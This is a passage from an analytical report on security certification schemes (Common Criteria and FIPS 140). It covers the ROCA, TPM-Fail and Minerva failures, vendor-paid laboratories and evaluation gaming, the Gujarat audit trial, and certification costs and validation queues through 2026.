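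Secrecy is a better explanation. Bernstein and Lange believe that Infineon never submitted the method to public review, and they quote the ROCA researchers' complaint that certification rewards secrecy. Under the scoring table, an attack that requires tightly held design information scores up to 11 extra points, so hiding the design makes a product look stronger. The secrecy gave little protection, because the pattern was visible in the public keys. Some of the ROCA researchers had published evidence of it in 2016. After the ROCA team announced its result, Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day, before the full paper appeared.

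It is still unclear whether the BSI failed to ask for a justification of the method or accepted a faulty one.

### TPM-Fail: a leak that the profile named

The evaluators who missed ROCA had the partial excuse that the mathematics was obscure, but *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) describes how a chip was broken through a well-known kind of attack that its profile explicitly covered.

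A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps a computer's keys out of reach, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The chip was an STMicroelectronics TPM certified at Common Criteria EAL4 with additions and FIPS 140-2 Level 2. Its Protection Profile required resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical effects such as power use or timing.

The leak was in ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. For each signature the chip picks a fresh secret number, *k*, and computes

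*s* = *k*⁻¹(*H*(*m*) + *dr*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *H*(*m*) is a hash of the message, and *n* is a public constant. The attacker can see *r* and *s*, so each signature gives one equation with two unknowns, *d* and a new *k*. Normally that isn't enough to find *d*, but if the attacker can pick out signatures whose *k* is unusually small, a technique called lattice reduction can find the one private key that fits them all.

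The STMicroelectronics chip apparently worked through each signature's secret number, *k*, bit by bit and skipped any zeros at the start, so signing took less time when *k* was small. Moghimi and colleagues could therefore pick out the signatures with a small *k* by timing them. They timed 40,000 signatures, which took about 80 minutes, and recovered the key from the fastest 35.

The researchers needed administrator rights on the machine to time the chip this precisely, but a TPM is supposed to protect keys even from an attacker with those rights. They also recovered a key over a local network from a server running VPN software in about five hours. That remote attack targeted Intel's firmware TPM, not the STMicroelectronics chip, although the paper's conclusion doesn't clearly distinguish the two. They tested separate TPM chips from two other makers and found no way to recover ECDSA keys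 from either.

The evaluation should have caught this leak. The laboratory's technical report is private, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers timed too few signatures, measured them too imprecisely or never tested this operation. Moghimi and colleagues concluded that the Common Criteria process needs to be reassessed and should keep changing as new attacks appear.

The score for this attack depends heavily on the estimate of time. Suppose experts took two months to find and develop it. That gives 7 points for time and 6 for expertise. Their custom driver and attack programs count as specialised equipment (4), and they needed less than a day with the target (1). They used only public information, which adds no points, so the total is 18. The chip would pass at level 3 and fail at levels 4 and 5.

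If the evaluators had instead assumed more than six months of work, the total would be 30 and the chip would pass at every level. Since the researchers released their code, a proficient person could repeat the attack in a day with standard equipment. That would bring the total to about 4, and the chip would fail at every level.

### Minerva: accurate certificates, insecure card

In *Minerva*, Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues found the same kind of timing leak in a smart-card chip and five software libraries. The card they tested, the Athena IDProtect, held certificates under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL4 with additions. The attack needed 2,100 signatures, an ordinary card reader and a Linux laptop, and took about half an hour.

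*Minerva*, CRoCS's page about the attack, traces the flaw to a cryptographic toolbox from the chipmaker Atmel. The toolbox, which had its own Common Criteria certificate from 2009, offered "secure" and "fast" versions of its signing functions. A note in its Security Target warned that the fast functions had no protection against power analysis and "must not be used for secure data". The vendor later confirmed to the researchers that the card's developers had used the fast functions anyway.

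Three evaluations failed to prevent this, though each may have been correct within its scope. The toolbox's Security Target disclosed that the fast functions were unprotected. The card's Common Criteria security requirements left out ECDSA, so the laboratory had no signing function to examine. The card's FIPS documents claimed resistance to side-channel attacks, but FIPS 140-2 did not require the laboratory to test for it.

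A runtime vendor could easily make the same mistake by buying a certified sandbox and running it in a mode that its certificate excludes. Someone would have to check how the product uses each certified component. The Common Criteria evaluation of the Athena card did not check this for signing.

The Minerva researchers also improved the mathematics so that they needed only about 900 signatures from the TPM-Fail data instead of 40,000, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2021). At the chip's signing speed, that cuts the collection time from 80 minutes to about two. The official score wouldn't change, because any time under a day already counts as zero.

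### What thousands of certificates show

Three famous failures are too few to show how certified products usually fare. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) looked for a general pattern in the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates.

They wrote software that downloads each certificate's public documents and compares the product with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the products they affect. The software counted an entry as a match only if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers then checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and found 89% of them correct.

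The software linked about 5% of active certificates (88) and 7% of archived certificates (274) to at least one vulnerability. The most common flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The mix of flaw types resembled that of open-source software. Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after certification.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because people keep finding flaws for as long as a product is in use, and many will inevitably come to light after any given date. The other 41% were already public when the product received its certificate, but the vendor may have patched them, or they may have been in parts of the product outside the evaluated boundary.

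Janovsky and colleagues then examined whether products that underwent stricter evaluation tended to have fewer or less severe flaws, counting only flaws disclosed while the certificate was valid. They used Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products held to higher requirements tended to have fewer or less severe flaws.

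| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with higher EALs had less severe flaws on average, but hardly fewer of them. EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings (rho = −0.28), so Janovsky and colleagues are generous in calling the severity relationships strong. They also write that they found no positive association, but they tested only for negative ones, and flaw remediation has two small positive associations.

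The correlation also excludes smart cards, although many of them hold the highest grades and some of the best-known failures at high assurance occurred in them. Smart-card makers seldom report flaws to the database, and the software found only two vulnerabilities in the whole category, ROCA and an attack on a chip in Google's Titan security key. It did not find Minerva.

Unreported flaws distort the figures for other products too. A vendor that encourages reports and publishes its mistakes will look less secure than one that does neither. This may be why flaw remediation, which requires the vendor to have a procedure for handling reported flaws, is associated with slightly more reported vulnerabilities.

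Better vendors may also choose higher EALs. Configuration management, which mostly means keeping track of versions and components, has the strongest correlation with severity. Good version records alone seem unlikely to make a flaw less severe, but a well-organised company would probably keep good records, write safer code and feel able to attempt a higher EAL. Product type could have a similar effect, since vendors of some kinds of product tend to seek higher EALs, and attackers also have fewer ways to reach those products.

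Janovsky and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because the database misses many flaws. Other errors raise the count, because about one match in nine was wrong and the software treated every part of a product as inside the evaluated boundary. For example, in one certificate for a network camera, the vendor assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the local network, but the study would still count a flaw in the camera's network interface against the certified product.

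The same data are much more convincing for tracing a known flaw. Certificates often cite the certificates of components, so the researchers could map which products depend on which chips and libraries. They linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those. For TPM-Fail, they identified six certificates with vulnerable firmware, while the original paper had named one. But automatic search alone would have missed the Estonian identity card, because the card used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. An expert had to recognise the library as the common element.

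The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification reduces flaws. It does support the narrower conclusion that, outside smart cards and among certified products with publicly known flaws, higher assurance levels went with somewhat less severe flaws. A buyer could treat a higher EAL as weak evidence of a more careful vendor, but has little reason to expect fewer patches.

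## Who pays the laboratory: incentives and gaming

Under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and this was true of the laboratories that missed ROCA and TPM-Fail. If one of them had found the flaw, its client would have faced a redesign and a delay. Because they didn't, much of the burden fell on people who had no say in choosing the laboratory, such as Estonian cardholders. Nobody has shown that payment caused those failures, but a laboratory paid by the vendor has a reason to search less thoroughly.

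In earlier arrangements, the examiner worked for the buyer. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) notes that the Ware Report of 1970, the US defence study behind the Orange Book, recommended that experts test each system on behalf of the agency responsible for running it. NASA went further with software for manned space flight. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, it hired a competitor of the system's developer and tied the fee to the number of bugs found.

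### The economic argument

*Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, makes the fullest case against letting vendors pay the laboratory. Ross Anderson also co-wrote the paper with Murdoch and Bond, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. In a standard example from economics, a town has 100 used cars for sale: 50 sound ones worth $2,000 each and 50 "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer about $1,500. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon almost every car on the market is a lemon. A trusted inspector would solve the problem, which is why certification exists and why a certificate is worth money to a vendor.

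The next premise is that vendors will choose the laboratory that asks the fewest questions or finishes soonest. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. These complaints are plausible but weak evidence, since a laboratory that loses a contract would prefer to attribute the loss to its high standards rather than its prices.

Choosing a lenient laboratory also pays off only if buyers treat all certificates alike, since otherwise its certificates would sell for less. Anderson and Fuloria compare this with British school-leaving exams, which competing companies sell to schools. Schools pick the exams they think are easiest, and universities are reluctant to favour one company's exam over another's because the government regulates them all. Licensing can therefore hide differences in quality by giving every provider the same official approval.

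Governments could still punish lenient laboratories, but the critics knew of none that had lost its licence. A dispute from the late 1990s suggests why. Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a relaxed Protection Profile and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government accepted the result. Disputing it would have meant challenging a laboratory the government had licensed itself, which would have undermined confidence in the whole system.

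The last premise is that whoever buys or approves the product often doesn't bear the loss when it fails. Banks in some countries told fraud victims that a thief could have used their PIN only if the victims had been careless or complicit. Anderson and Fuloria link this to a 50% rise in British card fraud over three years, though fraud can rise for many other reasons.

This premise is much weaker when a government agency buys a firewall for its own network, because the agency suffers if the firewall fails. Anderson and Fuloria accept this point for industrial control systems. They would let plant owners drive certification and choose between private certifiers, because the owners bear real losses and know their equipment. (ABB, which makes control systems, funded Fuloria's research.) Agent runtimes fall in between. In the sales task, the leak would embarrass the company that runs the agent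 and perhaps get it sued, but the customers listed in the table would lose their privacy.

### A worked example

Suppose a product has one serious flaw. If the laboratory finds it, repairs and delay cost the vendor $250,000. If the laboratory misses it, attackers exploit it and buyers lose $2 million. A strict and a lenient laboratory compete for the contract, and a certificate from either would bring the vendor the same sales. All the figures are invented.

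| | Strict laboratory | Lenient laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 80% | 20% |
| Vendor's expected cost of repair and delay | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| **Vendor's expected total** | **$400,000** | **$200,000** |
| Buyers' expected loss | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |

The vendor saves $200,000 by choosing the lenient laboratory, but buyers' expected losses rise by $1.2 million. Even if the strict laboratory charged nothing, the vendor would be no better off choosing it.

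If lawsuits or damage to its reputation make the vendor bear more than a sixth of buyers' losses, the strict laboratory becomes the cheaper choice for the vendor. A vendor with a famous brand may already bear that much.

Now suppose each laboratory's fee includes $50,000 of profit. The strict laboratory loses the contract and earns nothing, so it could gain up to $50,000 by becoming lenient. If its licence is worth $1 million in future profits, a 5% chance of losing it would cancel that gain, but a threat that no government has ever carried out probably wouldn't.

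If a public body assigns the laboratory and pays it a flat $200,000, the laboratory no longer has to please the vendor, but it still has a financial reason to do less work. If a thorough examination costs it $150,000 and a light one $100,000, the light one doubles its profit. Somebody therefore has to check the work, and there has to be a penalty for light examinations. If inspectors repeat one evaluation in five and always recognise a light one, the penalty must exceed $250,000 to make thorough work more profitable on average.

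### The PIN-entry devices

When a customer paid by card in a British shop in the mid-2000s, the card and the terminal exchanged the card's details and the PIN without encryption. Anyone who tapped that connection could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from any machine that still accepted strips. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) report buying two of the most widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each.

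Both terminals had passed Visa's security approval. To pass, a terminal had to meet one of several requirements, for example that installing a PIN-stealing bug would take over ten hours or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a Common Criteria evaluation. The evaluation's Protection Profile required the terminal to detect an added tapping device or respond to it automatically.

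Ingenico had fitted a switch that detected opening and a fine mesh that detected drilling. But the back of the terminal had a compartment for expansion cards, which any user could open, and the circuit board behind it had holes a millimetre wide. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through and touched the line that carried the card details and the PIN. This left no marks on the outside, and a recorder would have fitted inside the compartment. Attacking the Dione terminal required a small drilled hole and a needle. The researchers then repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, with the owner's consent, and captured a journalist's PIN.

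The researchers had sent a draft of their findings to the companies and authorities in November 2007. They asked to see the evaluation reports, and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. Visa and Ingenico gave no answers. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione design, referred them to the others. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described. It refused to name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it, and said that evaluators had to work under non-disclosure agreements. It also said that it knew of no credible evaluation process "which makes evaluation reports publicly available".

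GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran Britain's Common Criteria scheme, told the researchers that the Common Criteria requires that for certified products. The Ingenico terminal had only been "evaluated". A licensed laboratory had examined it and APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report, without any government body taking part. GCHQ would object if a vendor falsely called a product "Common Criteria certified", but anyone could use the word "evaluated". Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS kept its approval in place.

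This evaluation skipped the government's review, so it is weak evidence about official Common Criteria certificates but much better evidence that the Common Criteria name was valuable without the review. Drimer and colleagues report that expert witnesses from the banking industry relied on a terminal's "certified" status in a court case. Murdoch and colleagues add that some vendors advertised their terminals as certified, even though APACS said only "evaluated".

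The profile may have set an impossible requirement, which would partly excuse the laboratory. The researchers also described, but did not build, a thin circuit that a criminal could slip into the card slot, and they doubted that any cheap terminal could resist it. But a laboratory that finds a requirement impossible should fail the product, and the paperclip attack was far simpler than the circuit.

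The banks had less to lose than their customers, and they saved perhaps a dollar a card on 70 million accounts by issuing cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN. Shell had a stronger reason to act, and it withdrew the terminals at its British fuel stations after criminals tampered with them in 2006. The supplier later sold its terminal business. A large buyer that bears the loss can apparently discipline a supplier in a way that certification does not, although by 2008 two manufacturers controlled most of the market and smaller shops took whatever terminal their bank offered.

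### How vendors game the process

The tachograph dispute is one documented case of shopping for a laboratory. Another comes from Iceland, where doctors objected to a national medical database on privacy grounds. Its promoters hired a British laboratory with little relevant expertise. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the resulting profile repeated the promoters' claims in Common Criteria jargon and left out flaws already discussed on Icelandic television. Anderson had published criticism of the database's security documents, so this is one side's account.

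Vendors can also shop between countries, as the fictional maker of JeffOS does in Microsoft's blog post. According to the post, every vendor also asked for the minimum changes that would pass. This is harmless if the requirements are good, because a vendor that meets them has done what buyers wanted. It matters more if the evaluator can decide how much is enough and wants the vendor's next contract. Narrowing the Security Target is often cheaper than either tactic.

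Vendors often lack people who can write the documents that evaluators expect, so they pay consultants to write them. The documents may then pass more easily without the product getting any better. In the Windows 2000 evaluation, the company that owned the laboratory also prepared the administrator's manual for Microsoft. The company had an interest in the manual passing, even if separate teams wrote and evaluated it.

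A vendor can also truthfully advertise a product as "in evaluation" once the work has begun, even if the product later fails or the vendor gives up. A buyer who doesn't know the procedure would take the phrase as an endorsement, much like APACS's "evaluated". There seems to be little published evidence on how often this misleads buyers.

Some industries shape the requirements their products are tested against. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock must resist picking but did not cover "bumping", in which an attacker inserts a cut-down key and taps it with a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open this way, and stricter laboratory testing to those standards would not have revealed it. Anderson and Fuloria say that the vendors had in effect written the standards, and had tested against threats they could already handle.

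### The schemes' reply

The bodies that run the schemes respond that commercial pressure can't do much harm because governments license the laboratories, review each evaluation and issue the certificate themselves. GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that these mechanisms "counter any tendency for such a 'race to the bottom'". Those who run the US scheme can now also cite its published tests.

Licensing is the least convincing part. The critics, writing between 2008 and 2012, could report only that they knew of no revoked licence, so some laboratories may have left quietly under pressure. Still, governments have reasons not to act, since they would have to admit that their own system had issued bad certificates, and the work might move abroad.

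A licence can also make a laboratory too eager to please the government. *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes a trial of encryption software in Britain's health service. GCHQ wanted a product that let a third party recover the keys. The £100,000 British product with this feature produced nothing usable, while a £3,000 Danish product without it worked. A licensed laboratory then reported the reverse. Anderson suggests that GCHQ told the laboratory what to write, or that its staff guessed what GCHQ wanted.

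Government review is a stronger check, because the reviewers don't depend on the vendor for their next contract. The PIN-entry case supports the schemes on this point, because it shows what can happen without them. But reviewers mostly read the laboratory's own account, so they can spot a missing test more easily than a vulnerability search that stopped too early, and they missed both ROCA and TPM-Fail.

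The published tests are the best answer to the critics, and the US scheme adopted them widely only after most of this criticism appeared. Strict and lenient laboratories now have to run the same steps and record the same evidence. Patel has also stopped evaluations over false claims, which is hard to reconcile with the view that laboratories pass whatever their clients submit. The vulnerability search remains the weak point, because evaluators still decide how much effort to spend on attacks that nobody has listed.

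To deal with unlisted attacks, Drimer and colleagues proposed mandatory rewards for outsiders who find flaws in certified products that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 per vulnerability at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The government body that licensed the laboratory would pay, so careless laboratories would cost their regulator money. Regulators would then have a reason to revoke those laboratories' licences, but also to dispute every reported flaw.

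### Paid seals on websites

Other markets provide some evidence of what happens when the applicant pays. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied two organisations that sold websites seals to display as a sign of trustworthy conduct. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau.

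A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman tested this on about half a million popular sites, using automated safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. In terms of the formula, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious of the site.

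The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. But Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and the ratings covered behaviour, such as heavy emailing, that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. In its defence, TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while its own programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", which is close to what Edelman was alleging.

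BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though these numbers are too small to show that its seal was better than none. So charging applicants does not inevitably make a certificate unreliable. However, BBBOnLine's stricter checks led to a backlog and only 631 privacy seals, and it later closed that programme to new applicants.

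Common Criteria laboratories check far more than TRUSTe did, and they can charge whether or not the product passes. Edelman points out that TRUSTe earned a fee only when it granted a seal. His study is therefore better evidence of the danger of easily obtained, unverified certificates than of how vendor payment affects a laboratory.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, but the state had safeguards similar to those in the security schemes. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and they could lose their certificates for false reports.

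*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

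The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of these for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

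Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the trial simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

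The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, but as of 2019 officials were still checking the reports on paper, without repeating measurements on site, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). This resembles the flat fee without inspectors in the worked example. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. Unlike Gujarat, neither state already had auditors or a court order requiring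 them.

The trial's findings apply only partly to security laboratories. Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing numbers, and nobody has shown that accredited security laboratories do that. Gujarat's 42 audit firms could also take on a new plant fairly easily, whereas an evaluator may need months to learn a complicated product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where learning the client's business is expensive.

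The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get a comparable number, and a second laboratory could likewise repeat a prescribed test, such as whether a runtime blocks the email to an outside address. But if the second laboratory finds a vulnerability that the first missed, the first may have been lenient or just unlucky, and if neither finds one, the product may still be insecure. Paying laboratories for accuracy would therefore work much better for prescribed tests than for the open-ended search for vulnerabilities, where a lenient laboratory can save the most effort.

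## Cost and delay: why certificates trail products

A vendor pays evaluation fees, commits staff time, and loses sales while the product waits for a certificate. By the time the certificate arrives, the vendor has often released a newer version that it doesn't cover.

### What a Common Criteria certificate costs

The most detailed official figures are more than twenty years old. Jean Schaffer, who ran the US scheme in 2004, said that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, and that an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. These figures came from the laboratories (Yasin, 2004, *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*).

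The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected its own sample of evaluation costs and durations from laboratories. The charts in GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) cover EAL2 to EAL4 and show costs of up to $350,000 and durations of up to 25 months, so Schaffer's $750,000 was probably unusual.

GAO also found that vendors and laboratories measure the time differently. Laboratories count from signing the contract to finishing testing, while vendors count from deciding to seek a certificate to receiving it. Vendors needed about six months on average to write the documents required before testing could start, so an evaluation that a laboratory counted as five months could easily take a vendor a year.

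More recent figures are vaguer. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) divides the cost into the vendor's own staff time, consultants, laboratory fees and certification fees. It cites an average of $250,000 over the life cycle of a certification, and says evaluations against a Protection Profile generally cost less because the vendor has fewer documents to write. Patel (2026) says only that evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

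The 2022 figure of $250,000 is about $160,000 in 2004 dollars, which is within Schaffer's range for EAL2. Certification doesn't seem to have become much more expensive in real terms, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

The cost per year depends on where the vendor certifies. The US scheme lists a product for two years, and most other schemes list it for five. A $250,000 certification therefore costs $125,000 a year under the US scheme and $50,000 a year under most others, before any renewal.

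### What the money buys

Schaffer said that every product evaluated so far had passed, that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of them, and that about 40% had gained or extended security features. NIAP officials later told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. The 30% figure and the officials' account can both be true if most of the flaws were not exploitable.

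If those averages applied at EAL2, vendors paid between $33,000 and $85,000 per fix. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that certification would be all right if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks. He thought vendors should spend the money on improving the product instead, given the prices they paid.

Cost per fix doesn't capture all the benefits of evaluation. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said it had improved how they developed software, which should also help products they never submit. But NIAP couldn't show whether the benefits justified the price. It had not collected data on the flaws that laboratories found, because the laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors.

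A vendor could also deal with a flaw by withdrawing the affected feature from the evaluation. The product would then still contain the flaw when it received its certificate.

### Where the months go

Patel attributes much of the delay to rework. Every test recording has to match the exact build under evaluation, so if the vendor changes the build halfway through, the laboratory may have to discard weeks of evidence. If the profile requires a feature the product lacks, the evaluation has to wait for a new firmware release.

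Random number generation causes a more awkward delay. The laboratory needs raw output from the physical source of randomness and an explanation of how that source works. The source is often inside a chip that the vendor bought from another company, so the vendor can't document it, and the chipmaker refuses to. The firmware on sale may also have no way to extract the raw data.

The government reviewers can be a bottleneck too. According to GAO, NIAP lost about ten validators in the 2005 fiscal year, and a replacement typically needed 12 to 24 months of training. A rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives a rough idea of the effect:

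average time in the system = average number in the system ÷ number leaving per month

In early 2006, 142 products were in evaluation in the US scheme and five to seven more entered each month. The total had risen by about one a month since Schaffer's speech, so perhaps four to six left each month. Dividing 142 by that departure rate gives an average stay of two to three years. This is longer than the laboratories reported, possibly because abandoned evaluations stayed in the count.

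Of the 18 federal agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the products on the evaluated list weren't the latest versions, and seven said the list lacked products they needed. Daniel Kent, who worked on federal sales at Cisco, told FCW (*GAO*, 2006) that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Government policy let an agency ask to defer compliance if the evaluated products didn't include the most current technology.

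Starting evaluation earlier would shorten the gap, and GAO found one vendor that had done so before its product went on sale. But NIAP's next director, Audrey Dale, told Route Fifty in 2007 that the scheme did not want to evaluate products still in development. Waiting avoids wasting work on builds that will change, but it also means the certificate will almost always arrive after the product's release.

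### The three bills for FIPS 140

A vendor seeking FIPS 140 validation pays the government and the laboratory, and also does a good deal of work itself. Only the government publishes its prices. NIST charges a fee to review each new module. The Level 1 fee, which was $6,000 in fiscal year 2018, has risen steadily.

| Fees in force from | New module, Level 1 | New module, Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2018 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
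| October 2019 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| December 2021 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| January 2024 | $14,000 | $17,000 |
| January 2025 (unchanged in 2026) | $16,000 | $19,000 |

The separate validation for a source of random numbers costs another $5,500. NIST can charge more if a report is complicated or badly prepared. For a Level 1 module, the total could therefore reach $26,000.

Laboratory fees are harder to estimate. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a presentation by the testing company Lightship Security for developers, warns that these fees "can be significant" but gives no figure. Laboratories seem to negotiate prices privately, so a small company can't easily tell in advance whether it can afford validation.

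The vendor's own engineers have to write the design documents, collect samples of random data, build tools to run the tests, support the laboratory's source code review and answer the government's comments. They also have to freeze the module's code while the laboratory works on it.

Lawlor advises vendors to save money by drawing the smallest usable boundary, because a larger one earns them "no brownie points". The fictional maker of JeffOS narrowed its claim for the same reason.

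### The CMVP queue from 2022 to 2026

The CMVP began accepting modules for review under FIPS 140-3 in 2022. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 had completed validation by February 2024. Corsec also published an independent monitoring project's figures for the average government wait, which rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days in May 2024 for FIPS 140-3. The wait for the older FIPS 140-2 stayed at about 400 days.

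In February 2024 the CMVP proposed "provisional" validation, later renamed "interim", for modules submitted before that year. The CMVP would rely more on the laboratories' reports and spend less time checking them. These certificates would last two years instead of the usual five and carry a warning, and the CMVP couldn't guarantee that agencies would accept them.

This was a worrying compromise, because the backlog had pushed the government into relying more on laboratories that vendors choose and pay.

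Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the 2024 measures had not shortened timelines much either. The CMVP had about 15 people and 236 modules in process, and it had issued only seven validations in August and September. Testing took two to four months, and modules then spent 13 to 15 months in the queue. The CMVP planned to speed up reviews of some simpler modules, such as Level 1 software, and to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

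NIST's list for 24 November 2026 suggests that the plan largely worked. It counts 182 modules in process and names 174 of them:

| Status | Modules |
|---|---|
| Pending review | 12 |
| Cost recovery (fee stage) | 2 |
| In review | 72 |
| Comments, awaiting the laboratory | 50 |
| Comments, awaiting the CMVP | 20 |
| Pending resubmission | 15 |
| Finalization | 3 |

Only 12 modules were waiting for a review to start, and eight of them had joined since 28 October. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting since 2025. NIST won't begin a review until the laboratory has paid, so these four may not be waiting for a reviewer. All 72 modules in review had entered that status on or after 30 July.

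The delay has partly shifted to a later stage of the process. Almost half of the named modules (85) were in an exchange of comments or awaiting resubmission. One set of Cisco routers had been waiting since January for its laboratory to answer comments. More reviewers wouldn't help much while the laboratory or vendor still has to respond.

### How long a module waits now

The dates on NIST's list show when each module entered its current status, not when it joined the queue. Little's law can roughly estimate the total time, but the completion rate has to be averaged over a long enough period. August and September 2025 were unusually slow, with seven validations, or 3.5 a month. Dividing the 236 modules in the queue by that rate would give 67 months, more than four times the wait Lawlor reported.

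A longer count comes from Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, which draws on a database of the public validation records. By December 2026 it contained 854 records for FIPS 140-3 modules. Subtracting the 19 from February 2024 leaves about 835 in 33 months, or roughly 300 in an average year and 25 a month:

182 modules ÷ 25 per month ≈ 7 months

This is probably somewhat optimistic, because the 835 include interim validations, which needed less review. At 15 completions a month, the average wait would be 12 months. But the recent rate seems closer to 25 a month. Hurst lists six certificates from November 2026 whose numbers appear to run from 5581 to 5601. If the CMVP numbers certificates in order, it issued at least 21 that month, which would put the average wait below nine months.

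A vendor should therefore expect the government's part to take about seven to nine months, a clear improvement on two years. Preparation and laboratory testing come first and add more time. Modules still at that earlier stage aren't among the 182. A separate list had 243 of them in September 2025.

### OpenSSL's nineteen months

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many products use for encryption. Version 3.5, released in April 2025, added ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both algorithms are intended to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The library received its FIPS certificate in November 2026, about 19 months after the release.

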